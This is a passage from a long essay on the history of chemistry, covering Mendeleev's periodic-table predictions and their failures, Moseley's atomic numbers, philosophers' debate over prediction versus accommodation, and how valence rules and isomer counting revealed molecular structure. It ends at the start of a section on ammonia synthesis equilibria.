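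Stewart is right that the five failures share a cause, but successes can share a cause too. Gallium and germanium fill adjacent places, and technetium and rhenium are in the same column. It seems more useful to ask what Mendeleev knew about the elements around each gap. Six of the fifteen forecasts, those for scandium, gallium, germanium, technetium, rhenium and protactinium, were for gaps of one or two places with known elements on both sides in the row. All six elements exist. For the last three, the forecast weight is just the average of the two neighbours' weights. Molybdenum (96) and ruthenium (104) give 100, tungsten (184) and osmium (195) give 189.5, and thorium (231) and uranium (240) give 235.5. Of the other nine forecasts, only those for polonium and francium came true.

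This division deserves some suspicion, because anyone can find a flattering one once the results are known. It does at least follow from Mendeleev's own rule that an element's neighbours determine its properties. His prediction of protactinium was also partly lucky, because thorium and uranium turned out to belong to a separate block of elements rather than to the columns where he had put them.

### A missing block of elements

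The five failures all fall where the lanthanides belong. These are fifteen very similar metals, from lanthanum to lutetium, with atomic weights from 139 to 175. Nearly all form R₂O₃ oxides, so Mendeleev's rule would put them in group III. Nothing in the lighter rows suggested that so many elements could share one place.

Mendeleev's rows alternated between seven elements and eleven, counting the iron and platinum metals of group VIII. Together they make 18, the correct length for the stretches that begin with potassium and rubidium. Stewart points out that he got this total partly because he counted copper, silver and gold twice, which offset the missing noble gases. The stretch that begins with caesium has 32 elements, but Mendeleev kept to his pattern and ended up with a large empty area, including the whole ninth row, where he expected relatives of niobium, cadmium and iodine. In 1871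 he wrote that the absence of a whole row "can hardly be an accident".

Chemists knew too little about the rare earths in 1871 for Mendeleev to do much better. By 1904 they had identified 13 of them, but he still included only lanthanum, cerium and ytterbium in his table. *The limits of Mendeleev's insight* (Stewart, 2019) describes how Henry Bassett published a table in 1892 with ten lanthanides in a block of their own, and how Alfred Werner did much the same in 1905. They did this without a theory of the atom, by dropping the alternating rows.

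### A missing column

In 1894 the physicist Lord Rayleigh and the chemist William Ramsay isolated argon from air. It would not react with anything they tried. Mendeleev had defined his columns by their oxides, so an element with no oxide did not fit in any column.

Its weight was a problem too. The gas's density gave a molecular weight of about 40. If each molecule had two atoms, as in oxygen and nitrogen, the atomic weight was 20, and if argon atoms travelled singly it was 40. Rayleigh and Ramsay settled this by measuring the speed of sound in the gas. From that they calculated γ, the ratio of the heat needed to warm the gas at constant pressure to the heat needed at constant volume. Rudolf Clausius had shown in 1857 that the share of the molecules' energy that goes into moving from place to place is

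1.5 × (γ − 1).

The ratio of a gas's two specific heats, γ, can be used to calculate the fraction of its molecules' energy that goes into moving from place to place. For nitrogen, γ is about 1.4, which gives a fraction of 0.6, and the rest of the energy goes into rotation. Rayleigh and Ramsay measured 1.66 for argon, which gives 0.99. A pair of atoms would almost certainly rotate, so argon's atoms had to be single and its atomic weight about 40. That put it next to potassium (39) and calcium (40), where the periodic table had no gap.

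Chemists suggested several ways to reconcile argon with the table. Mendeleev favoured the idea that argon was nitrogen with three atoms per molecule, which would weigh 42. Rayleigh and Ramsay considered a mixture of 93.3% of an element weighing 37 and 6.7% of one weighing 82, percentages they chose to make the average 40. The physicist Arthur Rücker was prepared to abandon the table if necessary, since it was "after all, an empirical law".

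In 1900 Ramsay proposed to Mendeleev that argon and its relatives form a new column between the halogens (fluorine, chlorine and so on) and the alkali metals (lithium, sodium and so on). Mendeleev had spent years trying to explain argon away, but he welcomed the proposal and later called it a "glorious confirmation" of his law. Scerri and Worrall argue that he was entitled to say so, because the gases might not have fitted the new column. Each gas's atomic weight had to fall between those of the halogen before it and the alkali metal after it. Neon (20) fits between fluorine (19) and sodium (23), krypton (82) between bromine (80) and rubidium (85), and xenon between iodine and caesium. Ramsay had also predicted neon's weight in 1897, the year before he and Morris Travers discovered the gas.

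But argon fails this test. Rayleigh and Ramsay's figure of 39.9 for its atomic weight is higher than potassium's 39.1. Mendeleev printed 38 in his 1904 table, which hides the problem.

### The wrong quantity

The periodic table places argon before potassium and tellurium before iodine, although the first element in each pair is heavier. Tellurium has to come before iodine because it behaves like selenium, while iodine behaves like bromine. Mendeleev concluded that chemists had measured tellurium's atomic weight incorrectly. Some of them repeated the measurement and reported values between 124 and 126, as he wanted, but these values later proved wrong.

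Mendeleev had made the same kind of argument about gallium's density, and in that case the new measurement was the better one. A chemist in the 1880s could not have told these cases apart using only the table. In both, an expert had made a careful measurement, Mendeleev had rejected it because it didn't fit, and someone had then obtained the value he expected.

This happens because most elements are mixtures of isotopes, atoms with the same chemistry but different masses. An atomic weight is an average over the mixture found on Earth. Natural tellurium contains a lot of its heavier isotopes, while natural iodine has only one isotope, of mass 127. Atomic weight is therefore a very good but imperfect guide to the order of the elements.

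The periodic table was a worse guide to how many elements were still undiscovered. In 1881 the French chemist Adolphe Wurtz pointed out that nickel and cobalt have almost the same atomic weight. He wrote that if cobalt had been unknown, nobody would have discovered it using Mendeleev's classification.

### Lighter than hydrogen

Mendeleev's worst predictions came late in his life. Many physicists had believed that light travels through an ether that fills all space, and he wanted to place it in the table as a very light, unreactive gas. The discovery of the noble gases had made such a substance seem more plausible. He also included the supposed element coronium, which had a little more evidence behind it. The light of the Sun's corona contained a green line that matched no known element, but the line later turned out to come from iron that had lost many of its electrons.

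To estimate the weight of the ether, Mendeleev divided the weight of each noble gas by that of a lighter one. Xenon over krypton gave 1.56, krypton over argon 2.15, and argon over helium 9.5. He extended this series to 23.6 for helium over the ether, which gave the ether a weight of 4 / 23.6 = 0.17.

Mendeleev had only three ratios to work from and no known element beyond the predicted one to check the result against. He also left out neon, which his layout placed in a different half of the column. With neon included, the ratios are 1.56, 2.15, 1.91 and 4.98, which show no steady trend to extend. In 1871, known elements on either side of each gap had limited the error, but here any atomic weight below 1 would have fit. He was no less confident, though, and wrote in 1904 that it seemed to him "impossible to deny" that elements lighter than hydrogen exist.

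### Moseley's whole numbers

In 1913 the English physicist Henry Moseley found a better quantity to order the elements by. He fired electrons at a sample of each element, which made it give off X-rays at a few sharp frequencies. He measured the frequencies by reflecting the X-rays from a crystal onto a photographic plate. A crystal reflects each wavelength strongly only at certain angles, so the position of a line on the plate gives the wavelength, and from that the frequency.

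Moseley found that the square root of the frequency rises by almost exactly the same amount from each element to the next. Here are modern measurements of the strongest line for five neighbouring metals.

| Element | Atomic weight | Square root of frequency (in units of 10⁹) | Atomic number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 55.85 | 1.244 | 26 |
| Cobalt | 58.93 | 1.294 | 27 |
| Nickel | 58.69 | 1.345 | 28 |
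| Copper | 63.55 | 1.395 | 29 |
| Zinc | 65.38 | 1.445 | 30 |

The atomic weights rise by 3.1, fall by 0.2, then rise by 4.9 and 1.8. The square roots rise by 0.050 or 0.051 every time. For this line the relation is approximately

√ν = k × (Z − 1),

where ν is the frequency, k is the same for every element, and Z is the atomic number. Cobalt comes before nickel, as its chemistry requires. By the same ordering argon is 18 and potassium 19, and tellurium is 52 and iodine 53.

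A missing element shows up as a step about twice the usual size. The square root of the X-ray frequency rises by 0.051 from niobium to molybdenum, but by 0.103 from molybdenum to ruthenium. There must be exactly one element between molybdenum and ruthenium, the one Mendeleev had named eka-manganese. In 1914 Moseley reported that three atomic numbers between aluminium (13) and gold (79) had no element: 43, 61 and 75. He had mistakenly assigned an element to 72, so the true total was four. From hydrogen to uranium, seven numbers still lacked a well-established element.

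Atomic numbers cleared up most of Mendeleev's errors at once. There are fifteen places from lanthanum (57) to lutetium (71), so chemists now knew how many lanthanides to look for. Hydrogen is 1 and helium is 2, which leaves no room for the six elements he had proposed between them, or for anything lighter than hydrogen.

Moseley had some theory to draw on, since Bohr's new model of the atom gave roughly the right value for k. But the model could not explain why similar elements recur after 8, 18 or 32 places. The quantum mechanics of the mid-1920s explained this, about a decade after Moseley had put the elements in the right order.

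Chemists could tell from a gap in the atomic numbers that an element was missing, but not where to find it, so the table's columns remained useful. Element 72 comes below zirconium, and in the 1920s Fritz Paneth used this to predict that it would occur in zirconium ores. Chemists found the element, hafnium, there in 1923.

### How much the successes proved

Philosophers have argued for decades about how much weight Mendeleev's successful predictions deserve. Peter Lipton wrote in 1991 that "sixty accommodations paled next to two predictions," where the accommodations were the known elements that the table was built to fit. Maher meant his coin-tossing example to explain why, as he claims, the discoveries of gallium and scandium transformed chemists' opinion of the table. By his count, they raised the number of elements supporting it from 62 in 1871 to 64. Maher thinks two more elements could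 not have made chemists so much more confident that germanium would be found unless they gave special credit for prediction.

Maher and Lipton both cite the Davy Medal, which the Royal Society awarded to Mendeleev in 1882, but it is poor evidence. As Scerri and Worrall show, the society gave the medal jointly to Lothar Meyer, who had predicted no elements. The citation praises the "marvellous regularity" among elements that chemists already knew, and it doesn't mention gallium or scandium. Akeroyd (2003), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table: a response to Scerri and Worrall*, objects that they make too much of this omission. That seems fair, since one citation doesn't show what chemists in general thought, but without the medal Maher and Lipton have little historical evidence left.

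The historian Stephen Brush examined 244 chemistry textbooks published between 1871 and 1890 in the United States, Britain, Germany and France. Of these, 76 mention the periodic law, and 43 of the 76 mention its successful predictions. Brush concluded that many chemists gave more credit for predicting an element than for placing a known one, "But not thirty-one times as much!" (62 divided by two). But among chemists' reasons for accepting the law, he ranked the new elements third, behind the pattern among known elements and the corrected atomic weights. Scerri and Worrall reply that if the predictions had been so persuasive, 33 of the 76 textbooks would not have left them out. It is hard to draw much from these figures either way, since an author might leave out gallium because it was rare and had few uses, or include it because it made a good story.

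Scerri and Worrall argue that a fact's support for a theory depends on whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory, not on the date of discovery in itself. Lecoq de Boisbaudran found gallium without knowing of Mendeleev's forecast, and could just as well have found it in 1868, before Mendeleev published his table. They call it "frankly bizarre" to suppose that gallium would then have supported the table much less. Rayleigh and Ramsay get no credit for their mixture of two gases, because they set the percentages to produce the answer. The philosopher Eric Barnes read the paper as a defence of prediction and complained that it offered no justification for that defence. Scerri replies in *Response to Barnes’s critique of Scerri and Worrall* that he and Worrall were arguing that accommodation is roughly as important as prediction.

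Barnes (2008) argues in *The Paradox of Predictivism* that a successful prediction is evidence that the predictor is credible, which is close to Maher's point about the coin tosses. Mendeleev is an awkward example for this argument, because he was as sure of his wrong ideas about the ether as he was of his correct prediction of gallium. His record was good evidence for his method where he could average the properties of neighbouring elements, but very little evidence of how he would do elsewhere.

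Schindler (2014), in *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table*, wants to count the corrected atomic weights as predictions too. That seems right, since later measurements could have contradicted them. Schindler thinks the corrections mattered because Mendeleev had ordered every element by a single quantity, atomic weight, despite some accepted measurements, and chemists needed a reason to believe that such a tidy scheme was real. Tellurium is the obvious difficulty, because the scheme led chemists to a wrong value for its atomic weight.

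The existence of the new elements alone was weak evidence for Mendeleev's table, because other chemists had also anticipated some of them. *The philosophical significance of Mendeleev's successful predictions* (Akeroyd, 2010) presents evidence that Lecoq de Boisbaudran and Cleve had foreseen gallium and scandium using the older method of triads, in which the middle one of three similar elements has about the average atomic weight of the other two. William Odling had left spaces for gallium and germanium in 1864, and John Newlands had predicted an element of weight 73, slightly closer to germanium's actual weight than Mendeleev's 72.

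Scerri and Worrall seem right in principle that a fact that played no part in building the table supports it equally well regardless of when chemists learned it. But outsiders can rarely check whether a fact played a part. Schindler notes that even historians struggle to establish which facts a scientist used, whereas nobody can adjust a theory to fit a measurement that doesn't exist yet. If chemists had known about gallium in 1868, Mendeleev could have used its properties to arrange the columns, and his readers would have had to take his word that he hadn't.

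### Superheavy elements

Chemists and physicists have now filled every place up to number 118, and the last few elements offer a new test of the columns. Laboratories make them a few atoms at a time by firing one nucleus at another, and the atoms soon decay. Seifert writes in *Prediction and discovery in the search for chemical elements* that researchers looking for further elements now rely mainly on a model of the nucleus to predict which combinations of protons and neutrons might last long enough to detect. The periodic table can't predict this because it puts all the isotopes of an element in one place.

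The periodic table should still help predict the chemistry of the heaviest elements, but there are signs that it may not. Flerovium, number 114, is directly below lead, but Seifert reports experiments in which it seemed about as volatile and unreactive as the noble gas radon, and in other respects more like mercury. Copernicium, number 112, also seems to behave like a noble gas, although that is less surprising because it is below mercury, which is itself volatile. For oganesson, number 118, calculations suggest that the arrangement of electrons in separate shells, which gives rise to the table's columns, starts to break down.

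This is probably because the electrons closest to such a highly charged nucleus move at a large fraction of the speed of light, which also changes the energies of the outer electrons. With so few atoms to study, none of these results is secure. Stewart is still worried, because chemists base almost everything they say about the elements from number 100 onwards on the columns those elements are supposed to belong to. Flerovium is also harder to predict than gallium was, because nobody has made an element below it and chemists have to extrapolate from lead and the lighter elements above.

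## How valence rules predicted which molecules can exist

Mendeleev inferred an element's valence from its oxide and used it to choose the element's column in his table. Organic chemists of the same era used valence to work out which molecules could exist and how many different compounds could share a formula, and many of their counts are still accepted.

### From combining power to structure

The idea of valence came from compounds of metals with carbon groups. In *On a New Series of Organic Bodies Containing Metals* (1852), the English chemist Edward Frankland described using concentrated sunlight to react tin with ethyl iodide in sealed glass tubes. This produced a compound of tin and ethyl, a group of two carbon and five hydrogen atoms. Tin alone forms two oxides, and the one with less oxygen readily takes up more. Tin with an ethyl group attached took up only the smaller amount, even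 when Frankland boiled the product with dilute nitric acid. The ethyl group seemed to fill a place that oxygen would otherwise have taken.

Frankland saw the same regularity in simpler compounds. Nitrogen, phosphorus, arsenic and antimony combine with three other atoms, as in NH₃, or with five, as in NH₄I. He wrote that an element's combining power "is always satisfied by the same number of these atoms", whatever kind they are. He offered no hypothesis about the cause. But in his own examples each element had two such numbers, and chemists argued for decades over whether valence is fixed.

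In 1858 August Kekulé (*Ueber die Constitution und die Metamorphosen der chemischen Verbindungen*) and Archibald Couper (*On a New Chemical Theory*) independently concluded that a carbon atom forms up to four bonds and that carbon atoms bond to one another. Couper argued for bonds between carbon atoms by pointing out that chemists could replace the hydrogen atoms in many carbon compounds with chlorine, one after another, without the molecule falling apart. He concluded that the carbon atoms must hold the molecule together.

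Couper was right about carbon despite using the wrong atomic weight for oxygen. He took it to be 8 instead of 16, so, as Chemistry World explains, he wrote propanol as C₃H₈O₂ rather than C₃H₈O. Oxygen atoms then seemed to come in pairs in every organic compound, which he explained by proposing a special attraction between them.

The Russian chemist Aleksandr Butlerov, in *A few words on the structure of bodies* (1861), named the pattern of connections between atoms "chemical structure". He didn't mean the atoms' positions in space. He wrote that chemists did not even know whether two atoms that act directly on each other are next to each other.

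Butlerov suspected that carbon's four bonds might differ, but gave up the idea after testing it, according to *Butlerov, Aleksandr Mikhailovich*, an encyclopedia biography. Unequal bonds would allow more isomers. For example, two carbons could join in several ways, giving several compounds with the formula C₂H₆. Chemists thought for years that there were two, "methyl" and "ethyl hydride". In 1864 Carl Schorlemmer treated both gases with chlorine and got the same ethyl chloride, so they were the same compound.

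### Which formulas the rule allows

In modern terms, a molecule is a graph, a set of points (atoms) joined by lines (bonds). Shojaei and Gross (2025), in *Counting Chemical Isomers with Multivariate Generating Functions*, trace this use of the word "graph" to the mathematician J. J. Sylvester's work on isomers. Four lines meet at every carbon atom, three at nitrogen, two at oxygen and one at hydrogen, with a double bond counting as two lines. Any connected graph that follows these rules is an allowed molecule, and two drawings with the same connections represent the same molecule.

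A chemist can exclude some formulas without drawing anything. Every bond uses one unit of valence at each end, so a molecule with n carbons and h hydrogens has (4n + h)/2 bonds. Joining n + h atoms into one piece takes at least n + h − 1 bonds. Therefore

(4n + h)/2 ≥ n + h − 1,

which simplifies to h ≤ 2n + 2. Kekulé gave this limit in 1858. Methane (CH₄), ethane (C₂H₆) and propane (C₃H₈) all reach it, and no stable hydrocarbon exceeds it.

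The number of hydrogens must also be even, because there are no half bonds. That excludes CH₃ and C₂H₅ as separate substances, and Couper wrote that isolating them "must ever remain impossible". That claim was too strong. In 1900 Moses Gomberg made a compound in which one carbon atom has only three bonds, and in 1929 Fritz Paneth detected free CH₃, which lasted a few thousandths of a second.

Two common gases already broke the rule in 1858. Carbon monoxide (CO) leaves two of carbon's four bonds unused, and nitric oxide (NO) has an odd total valence. Couper accounted for carbon monoxide by proposing that carbon has two grades of combination, a lower and a higher. Nobody could explain why carbon showed the higher grade in almost all its other compounds.

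### Counting the alkanes

Alkanes are hydrocarbons with the maximum number of hydrogens, 2n + 2 for n carbons, so they have no rings or double bonds. A chemist can draw just the carbon atoms, since hydrogen fills the remaining bonds. Here are all the arrangements for four and five carbons.

```
C4H10    C-C-C-C      C-C-C
                        |
                        C

C5H12    C-C-C-C-C    C-C-C-C      C
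                        |          |
                        C        C-C-C
                                   |
                                   C
```

We can check that the second list is complete by going through the possible lengths of the longest chain. If it has five carbons, no carbons are left to place. If it has four, the fifth carbon must go on one of the two inner atoms, which are equivalent, since putting it on an end would lengthen the chain. If it has three, both remaining carbons must go on the middle atom. The longest chain can't be shorter than that, so there are three pentanes.

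Butlerov predicted two butanes and three pentanes in 1864, according to his biography, and reported making the second butane in 1866. His student Mikhail Lvov made the last of the pentanes around 1870. An extra isomer would have refuted these counts, but a missing one might simply not have been made yet.

The numbers grow quickly.

| Carbon atoms | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
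| Alkanes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 18 | 35 | 75 |

It is easy to make mistakes when listing 75 skeletons by hand, so mathematicians looked for a way to count them without drawing them. Cayley (1875), in *On the Analytical Forms Called Trees*, treated an alkane's skeleton as a tree, a connected graph with no rings, in which each carbon has at most four links. The middle of a tree is one atom if its longest path contains an odd number of atoms, and two adjacent atoms if the number is even. Of the three pentanes, the straight chain and the cross have one middle atom and the other has two. Removing the middle leaves smaller branches, which can be counted in the same way, beginning with the smallest.

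In a short note the same year, Cayley published totals for up to 13 carbons. Rains and Sloane (2002) point out in *On Cayley's Enumeration of Alkanes (or 4-Valent Trees)* that the last two are wrong. He gave 357 and 799, but the correct numbers are 355 and 802, which another author published in 1880. A count from 1931 is too low by exactly 1,000 for 19 carbons. Laboratories were unlikely to catch these calculation errors, because checking a total would have meant making hundreds of compounds, and the total reaches 366,319 for 20 carbons.

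Being on the list doesn't guarantee that a molecule can exist. Long chains of oxygen atoms satisfy the rule, but Shojaei and Gross exclude them because they would quickly fall apart. Some alkanes are doubtful too. One alkane with 17 carbons has four bulky, branched groups attached to a central carbon. Every valence is correct, but the groups seem too crowded to fit, and nobody has made the compound.

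### Körner's method for benzene

Benzene, C₆H₆, has eight fewer hydrogens than the limit for six carbons. Each missing pair of hydrogens means one ring or one extra bond, so benzene needs a total of four rings or extra bonds. In 1865 Kekulé proposed that its carbons form a closed chain with one hydrogen on each. If single and double bonds alternate around the ring, the three extra bonds and the ring make four. Zeller, Bächle and colleagues, in *Die Benzolformel*, credit Adolf Claus with the first such hexagon, in 1866.

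Kekulé also inferred from the known compounds that benzene's six hydrogens are equivalent, so that replacing any one of them with bromine gives the same product. If the carbons are numbered 1 to 6 around the ring, two bromine atoms can be on neighbouring carbons (1,2, called ortho), on carbons with one carbon between them (1,3, meta) or on opposite carbons (1,4, para). Chemists knew three dibromobenzenes but had no direct way to tell which compound had which arrangement.

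Wilhelm Körner, a former assistant of Kekulé's, found that chemists could identify the dibromobenzene isomers by adding a third bromine atom to each and counting the different products.

| Starting compound | Where the third bromine goes | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Ortho (1,2) | 3 or 6 gives 1,2,3; 4 or 5 gives 1,2,4 | 2 |
| Meta (1,3) | 2 gives 1,2,3; 4 or 6 gives 1,2,4; 5 gives 1,3,5 | 3 |
| Para (1,4) | 2, 3, 5 or 6 gives 1,2,4 | 1 |

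Some of these products look different until someone renumbers the ring. For example, 1,3,4 is the same as 1,2,4 counted in the other direction.

The method depends on finding every product. If the meta compound yields too little of one product for the chemist to notice, it looks like the ortho compound. Three products identify meta beyond doubt, but a single product is weaker evidence for para because the chemist may have missed others. The chemist can cross-check the result by identifying the products, since 1,3,5-tribromobenzene can come only from meta, the 1,2,3 isomer from ortho or meta, and the 1,2,4 isomer from any of the three.

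Körner also proved that the six positions in benzene are equivalent, which Kekulé had only inferred. In his Yale lecture *Determining Chemical Structure by Isomer Counting (1869)*, McBride (2009) calls this the outstanding example of such reasoning at a time when most structures were inspired guesses. He says chemists widely ignored it because Körner was in Palermo, far from the most influential chemists.

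Counting products could not establish that benzene is a hexagon, though. Claus had also drawn a triangular prism with a carbon at each corner and no double bonds, and Albert Ladenburg adopted it in 1869. Two bromines on a prism can sit on the same triangle, on the same upright edge, or diagonally across a rectangular face. Adding a third bromine gives three, one and two products respectively. The hexagon gives the same numbers, and the two structures also match for any other set of substituents, as long as mirror images count as one compound.

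Chemists needed other evidence. Each carbon in the prism is joined to three others. According to Zeller and colleagues, the prism gained support in 1880, when chemists broke down a benzene compound and thought the product contained a carbon joined in this way. Kekulé then showed that the product was an unbranched chain of four carbons.

### One isomer too few

A hexagon with alternating single and double bonds should give four dibromobenzenes, but chemists only ever found three. The two carbons that carry bromine in the ortho compound could have either a single or a double bond between them, which would make two ortho compounds instead of one.

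George Pólya's counting theorem, published in the 1930s, makes the source of the extra isomer easy to see. For each symmetry of the ring, count the ways of placing two bromines that the symmetry leaves unchanged, then take the average. A regular hexagon has 12 symmetries. Doing nothing leaves all 15 placements unchanged, a half-turn leaves 3, each of the six reflections leaves 3, and the other rotations leave none:

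(15 + 3 + 6 × 3) / 12 = 3.

If benzene had alternating single and double bonds, the half-turn, the two sixth-turns and three of the reflections would swap single bonds with double ones, so they would not be symmetries. Six symmetries would remain. The number of isomers with two identical substituents is the average number of pairs of positions that a symmetry leaves unchanged, which would be (15 + 3 × 3) / 6 = 4. Chemists found only three, so benzene evidently has the full symmetry of the hexagon.

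In 1872 Kekulé suggested that benzene switches constantly between its two possible arrangements, so that all the bonds are the same on average. This made the predicted number of isomers match the observed number, but he had added the idea to fit a result that was already known. Zeller and colleagues note that it also failed to explain why benzene is so much less reactive than other compounds with double bonds. In the same year Lothar Meyer drew each carbon's leftover valence pointing to the middle of the ring. His formula was closer to the modern one, but most chemists overlooked it.

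Later measurements showed that the bonds between carbons in benzene are neither single nor double. LibreTexts' *The Benzene Problem* describes benzene as a flat ring with neighbouring carbons 1.390 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A typical single bond between carbons is about 1.54 ångströms long, and a double bond is about 1.34.

### Bonds in three dimensions

For some formulas, chemists found more compounds than the graphs allowed, which was harder to explain away than finding too few. Lactic acid from muscle rotates the plane of polarised light and the lactic acid they obtained from sour milk did not, yet they could find only one structure for both.

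Jacobus van 't Hoff and Joseph Le Bel explained this in 1874 by arranging carbon's four bonds towards the corners of a tetrahedron. A flat square would have given two forms of dichloromethane, CH₂Cl₂, with the chlorines either side by side or opposite each other, but chemists knew of only one. Any two corners of a tetrahedron are neighbours, so a tetrahedral carbon gives only one form. But if a carbon carries four different groups, there are two possible arrangements, which are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Chemists call such a carbon asymmetric. Lactic acid has one, attached to H, OH, CH₃ and COOH. The acid from sour milk was an equal mixture of the two forms.

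Stereoisomers are compounds whose atoms are connected in the same way but arranged differently in space. Each asymmetric carbon has two possible arrangements, so a molecule with n of them has at most 2ⁿ stereoisomers. The number is smaller if the molecule has identical halves. Tartaric acid has two asymmetric carbons, but two of the four combinations are the same molecule turned round, which leaves three stereoisomers, all of which chemists already knew.

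Van 't Hoff also made a riskier prediction, about allenes, compounds with three carbons in a row joined by two double bonds. In his model, the groups at one end are at right angles to those at the other, so some allenes should have mirror-image forms even though they have no asymmetric carbon. McBride (2009) notes in *Van't Hoff's Tetrahedral Carbon and Chirality* that chemists did not observe such allenes for another 61 years.

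### How Fischer identified glucose

Glucose is an aldohexose, a sugar with a chain of six carbons that has CHO at the top and CH₂OH at the bottom. The four carbons in between are asymmetric, which gives 2⁴ = 16 aldohexoses. In a standard drawing, the OH group on each of these carbons points right (R) or left (L), so a string such as RLRR describes one sugar. In 1891 Emil Fischer worked out which string describes glucose.

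He could not tell a sugar from its mirror image, so he assumed that the lowest OH group in glucose points right, which left eight strings. Chemists could make both glucose and another aldohexose, mannose, by adding a carbon to the top of arabinose, a five-carbon sugar. Glucose and mannose must therefore differ only at the top asymmetric carbon, so the eight strings form four pairs.

Fischer then oxidised both ends of each sugar to the same acid group. If the string reads the same in both directions, the resulting acid is identical to its mirror image and can't rotate polarised light. The acids from glucose, mannose and arabinose all rotate it.

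| Pair | Could it be glucose and mannose? |
|---|---|
| RRRR and LRRR | No: RRRR reads the same in both directions |
| RLRR and LLRR | Yes |
| RRLR and LRLR | No: arabinose would be RLR, which reads the same in both directions |
| RLLR and LLLR | No: RLLR reads the same in both directions |

Fischer still had to determine which of the two remaining candidates was glucose. Turning an acid upside down reverses its string and swaps R with L. This leaves LLRR unchanged, so only one sugar can give that acid, but it turns RLRR into LLRL, so two different sugars give the same acid. Fischer made a second sugar, gulose, from the acid that glucose forms, so glucose had to be RLRR.

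His assumption about the lowest OH group had an even chance of being right. Johannes Bijvoet showed with X-rays in 1951 that it was. Chemists have since made all 16 aldohexoses.

### Metals with a second kind of valence

Compounds of metals with ammonia were harder to explain with valence rules. In CoCl₃, the chlorines use up cobalt's valence of three, and in ammonia, NH₃, the hydrogens use up nitrogen's. Neither should be able to form more bonds, but together they form stable, brightly coloured compounds such as CoCl₃·6NH₃, CoCl₃·5NH₃ and CoCl₃·4NH₃. Kekulé, who held that valence is fixed, classed awkward cases like these as "molecular compounds", in which whole molecules cling together. This preserved the rule but made it very hard to test.

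In 1893 Alfred Werner proposed that metals have two kinds of valence. Cobalt's primary valence is three, which balances three chlorines. Its secondary valence is six, the number of atoms or molecules it holds directly around it. With six ammonias, all three chlorines are outside this group, and silver nitrate precipitates them at once. With five ammonias, one chlorine takes the empty place, and silver nitrate precipitates only the other two. With four, it precipitates one. Chemists already had results of this kind, so Werner was mostly fitting his theory to known results rather than predicting new ones.

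Werner tested the shape of cobalt complexes by counting isomers. In CoCl₃·4NH₃, two chlorines and four ammonias surround the cobalt. A flat hexagon or a prism would allow three isomers, as with dibromobenzene. An octahedron allows two, with the chlorines adjacent or opposite. In 1893 chemists knew only a green form. Werner made a violet one in 1907, and nobody found a third. In 1911 his laboratory also separated a cobalt compound into mirror-image forms, which an octahedral arrangement allows and a flat one does not. This was stronger evidence than the missing third isomer because it was a positive result.

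### What electrons explained

Lewis proposed in 1916 that a bond is a pair of electrons shared by two atoms, and that most atoms share electrons until they have eight in their outer shell. This is the octet rule. Carbon has four outer electrons and needs four more, so it forms four bonds. Nitrogen has five and forms three, oxygen has six and forms two, and fluorine has seven and forms one. Chemists had been inferring these numbers from formulas for sixty years before Lewis's proposal.

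The octet rule also accounted for carbon monoxide. Carbon and oxygen have ten outer electrons between them, and each atom gets eight if they share three pairs. Nitric oxide has eleven, an odd number, so it remained an exception. Lewis had no mechanism to explain why electrons pair up or why eight is special. Quantum mechanics later explained that two electrons with opposite spins can occupy the same orbital, or region around the nuclei. The outer shell of carbon, nitrogen or oxygen has four orbitals, so it holds eight electrons.

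Diborane, B₂H₆, which Alfred Stock made in 1912, fits neither Lewis's account nor the older rule. Boron forms three bonds and hydrogen one, so the valences add up to 12, enough for six bonds, but joining eight atoms takes at least seven. The molecule also has only 12 outer electrons, enough for six of Lewis's shared pairs. In 1943 Christopher Longuet-Higgins, then an undergraduate at Oxford, and his tutor R. P. Bell argued that two of the hydrogens form bridges between the borons, and that in each bridge a single pair of electrons holds three atoms together. Later measurements confirmed this. No whole-number valence for boron would have led to the right structure as long as hydrogen was limited to one bond.

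Xenon already has eight outer electrons, and most chemists took the octet rule to mean that it could not form compounds. Linus Pauling disagreed and predicted in 1933 that xenon would combine with fluorine. An attempt to make such a compound failed, and few people tried again. In 1962 Neil Bartlett found that platinum hexafluoride can remove an electron from an oxygen molecule. He noticed that removing one from a xenon atom takes almost the same energy, about 12.1 electronvolts, so he mixed xenon with platinum hexafluoride and got an orange-yellow solid. Within months, other chemists had made a xenon fluoride by heating the two elements together.

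Bartlett reasoned more like Mendeleev than like Lewis, because he compared a measured property of two substances and expected them to react alike. The octet rule was a good summary of known compounds, but it did not justify skipping the experiment.

Quantum mechanics added most where the valence rule could list possible molecules but not predict how they behave. The rule allows rings of four, six or eight carbons with alternating single and double bonds, but it doesn't distinguish the six-carbon ring, benzene, from the other two. When Richard Willstätter made the eight-carbon ring in 1911, it reacted like an ordinary compound with double bonds. In 1931 Erich Hückel calculated that flat rings are especially stable when 4n + 2 electrons spread around the whole ring, where n is a whole number. Benzene has six such electrons, so it meets this condition, while rings with four or eight do not.

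The electron theory of bonding did not change the alkane counts, Körner's two, three and one products, or the limit of 2ⁿ stereoisomers. These results depend only on how many bonds each atom forms and which positions are equivalent, and the theory confirmed both for ordinary carbon compounds. Shojaei and Gross still give carbon four links, oxygen two and hydrogen one. They are partly interested in the sea, where the variety of dissolved carbon compounds may limit how fast bacteria consume them.

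## How thousands of trials found the ammonia catalyst, and what the mechanism added later

Valence let chemists list every possible molecule with a given formula, but in 1909 they had no such list of catalysts. Nobody knew why platinum speeds up one reaction and iron another, so BASF's chemists had to screen materials for an ammonia catalyst. They did have a target, because they knew how much ammonia a perfect catalyst would give.

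### What chemists could calculate in advance

The reaction is

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃.

It runs in both directions and eventually reaches equilibrium, where ammonia forms as fast as it breaks down. A catalyst gets the gases to equilibrium sooner but doesn't change how much ammonia is there when they arrive. Four molecules turn into two, so high pressure favours ammonia. The reaction also gives off heat, so high temperature favours breakdown. For a mixture of three parts hydrogen to one part nitrogen, ammonia's share of the gas at equilibrium is approximately

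x = 0.325 × √K × P,

where P is the pressure and K is a number that falls as the temperature rises. This holds while x is small, and it means that doubling the pressure nearly doubles the yield. Here are approximate equilibrium shares.

| Temperature | 1 atm | 30 atm | 100 atm | 200 atm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 °C | 2.2% | 32% | 52% | 63% |
| 400 °C | 0.4% | 11% | 25% | 36% |
| 500 °C | 0.13% | 3.6% | 10% | 18% |
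| 600 °C | 0.05% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 8% |

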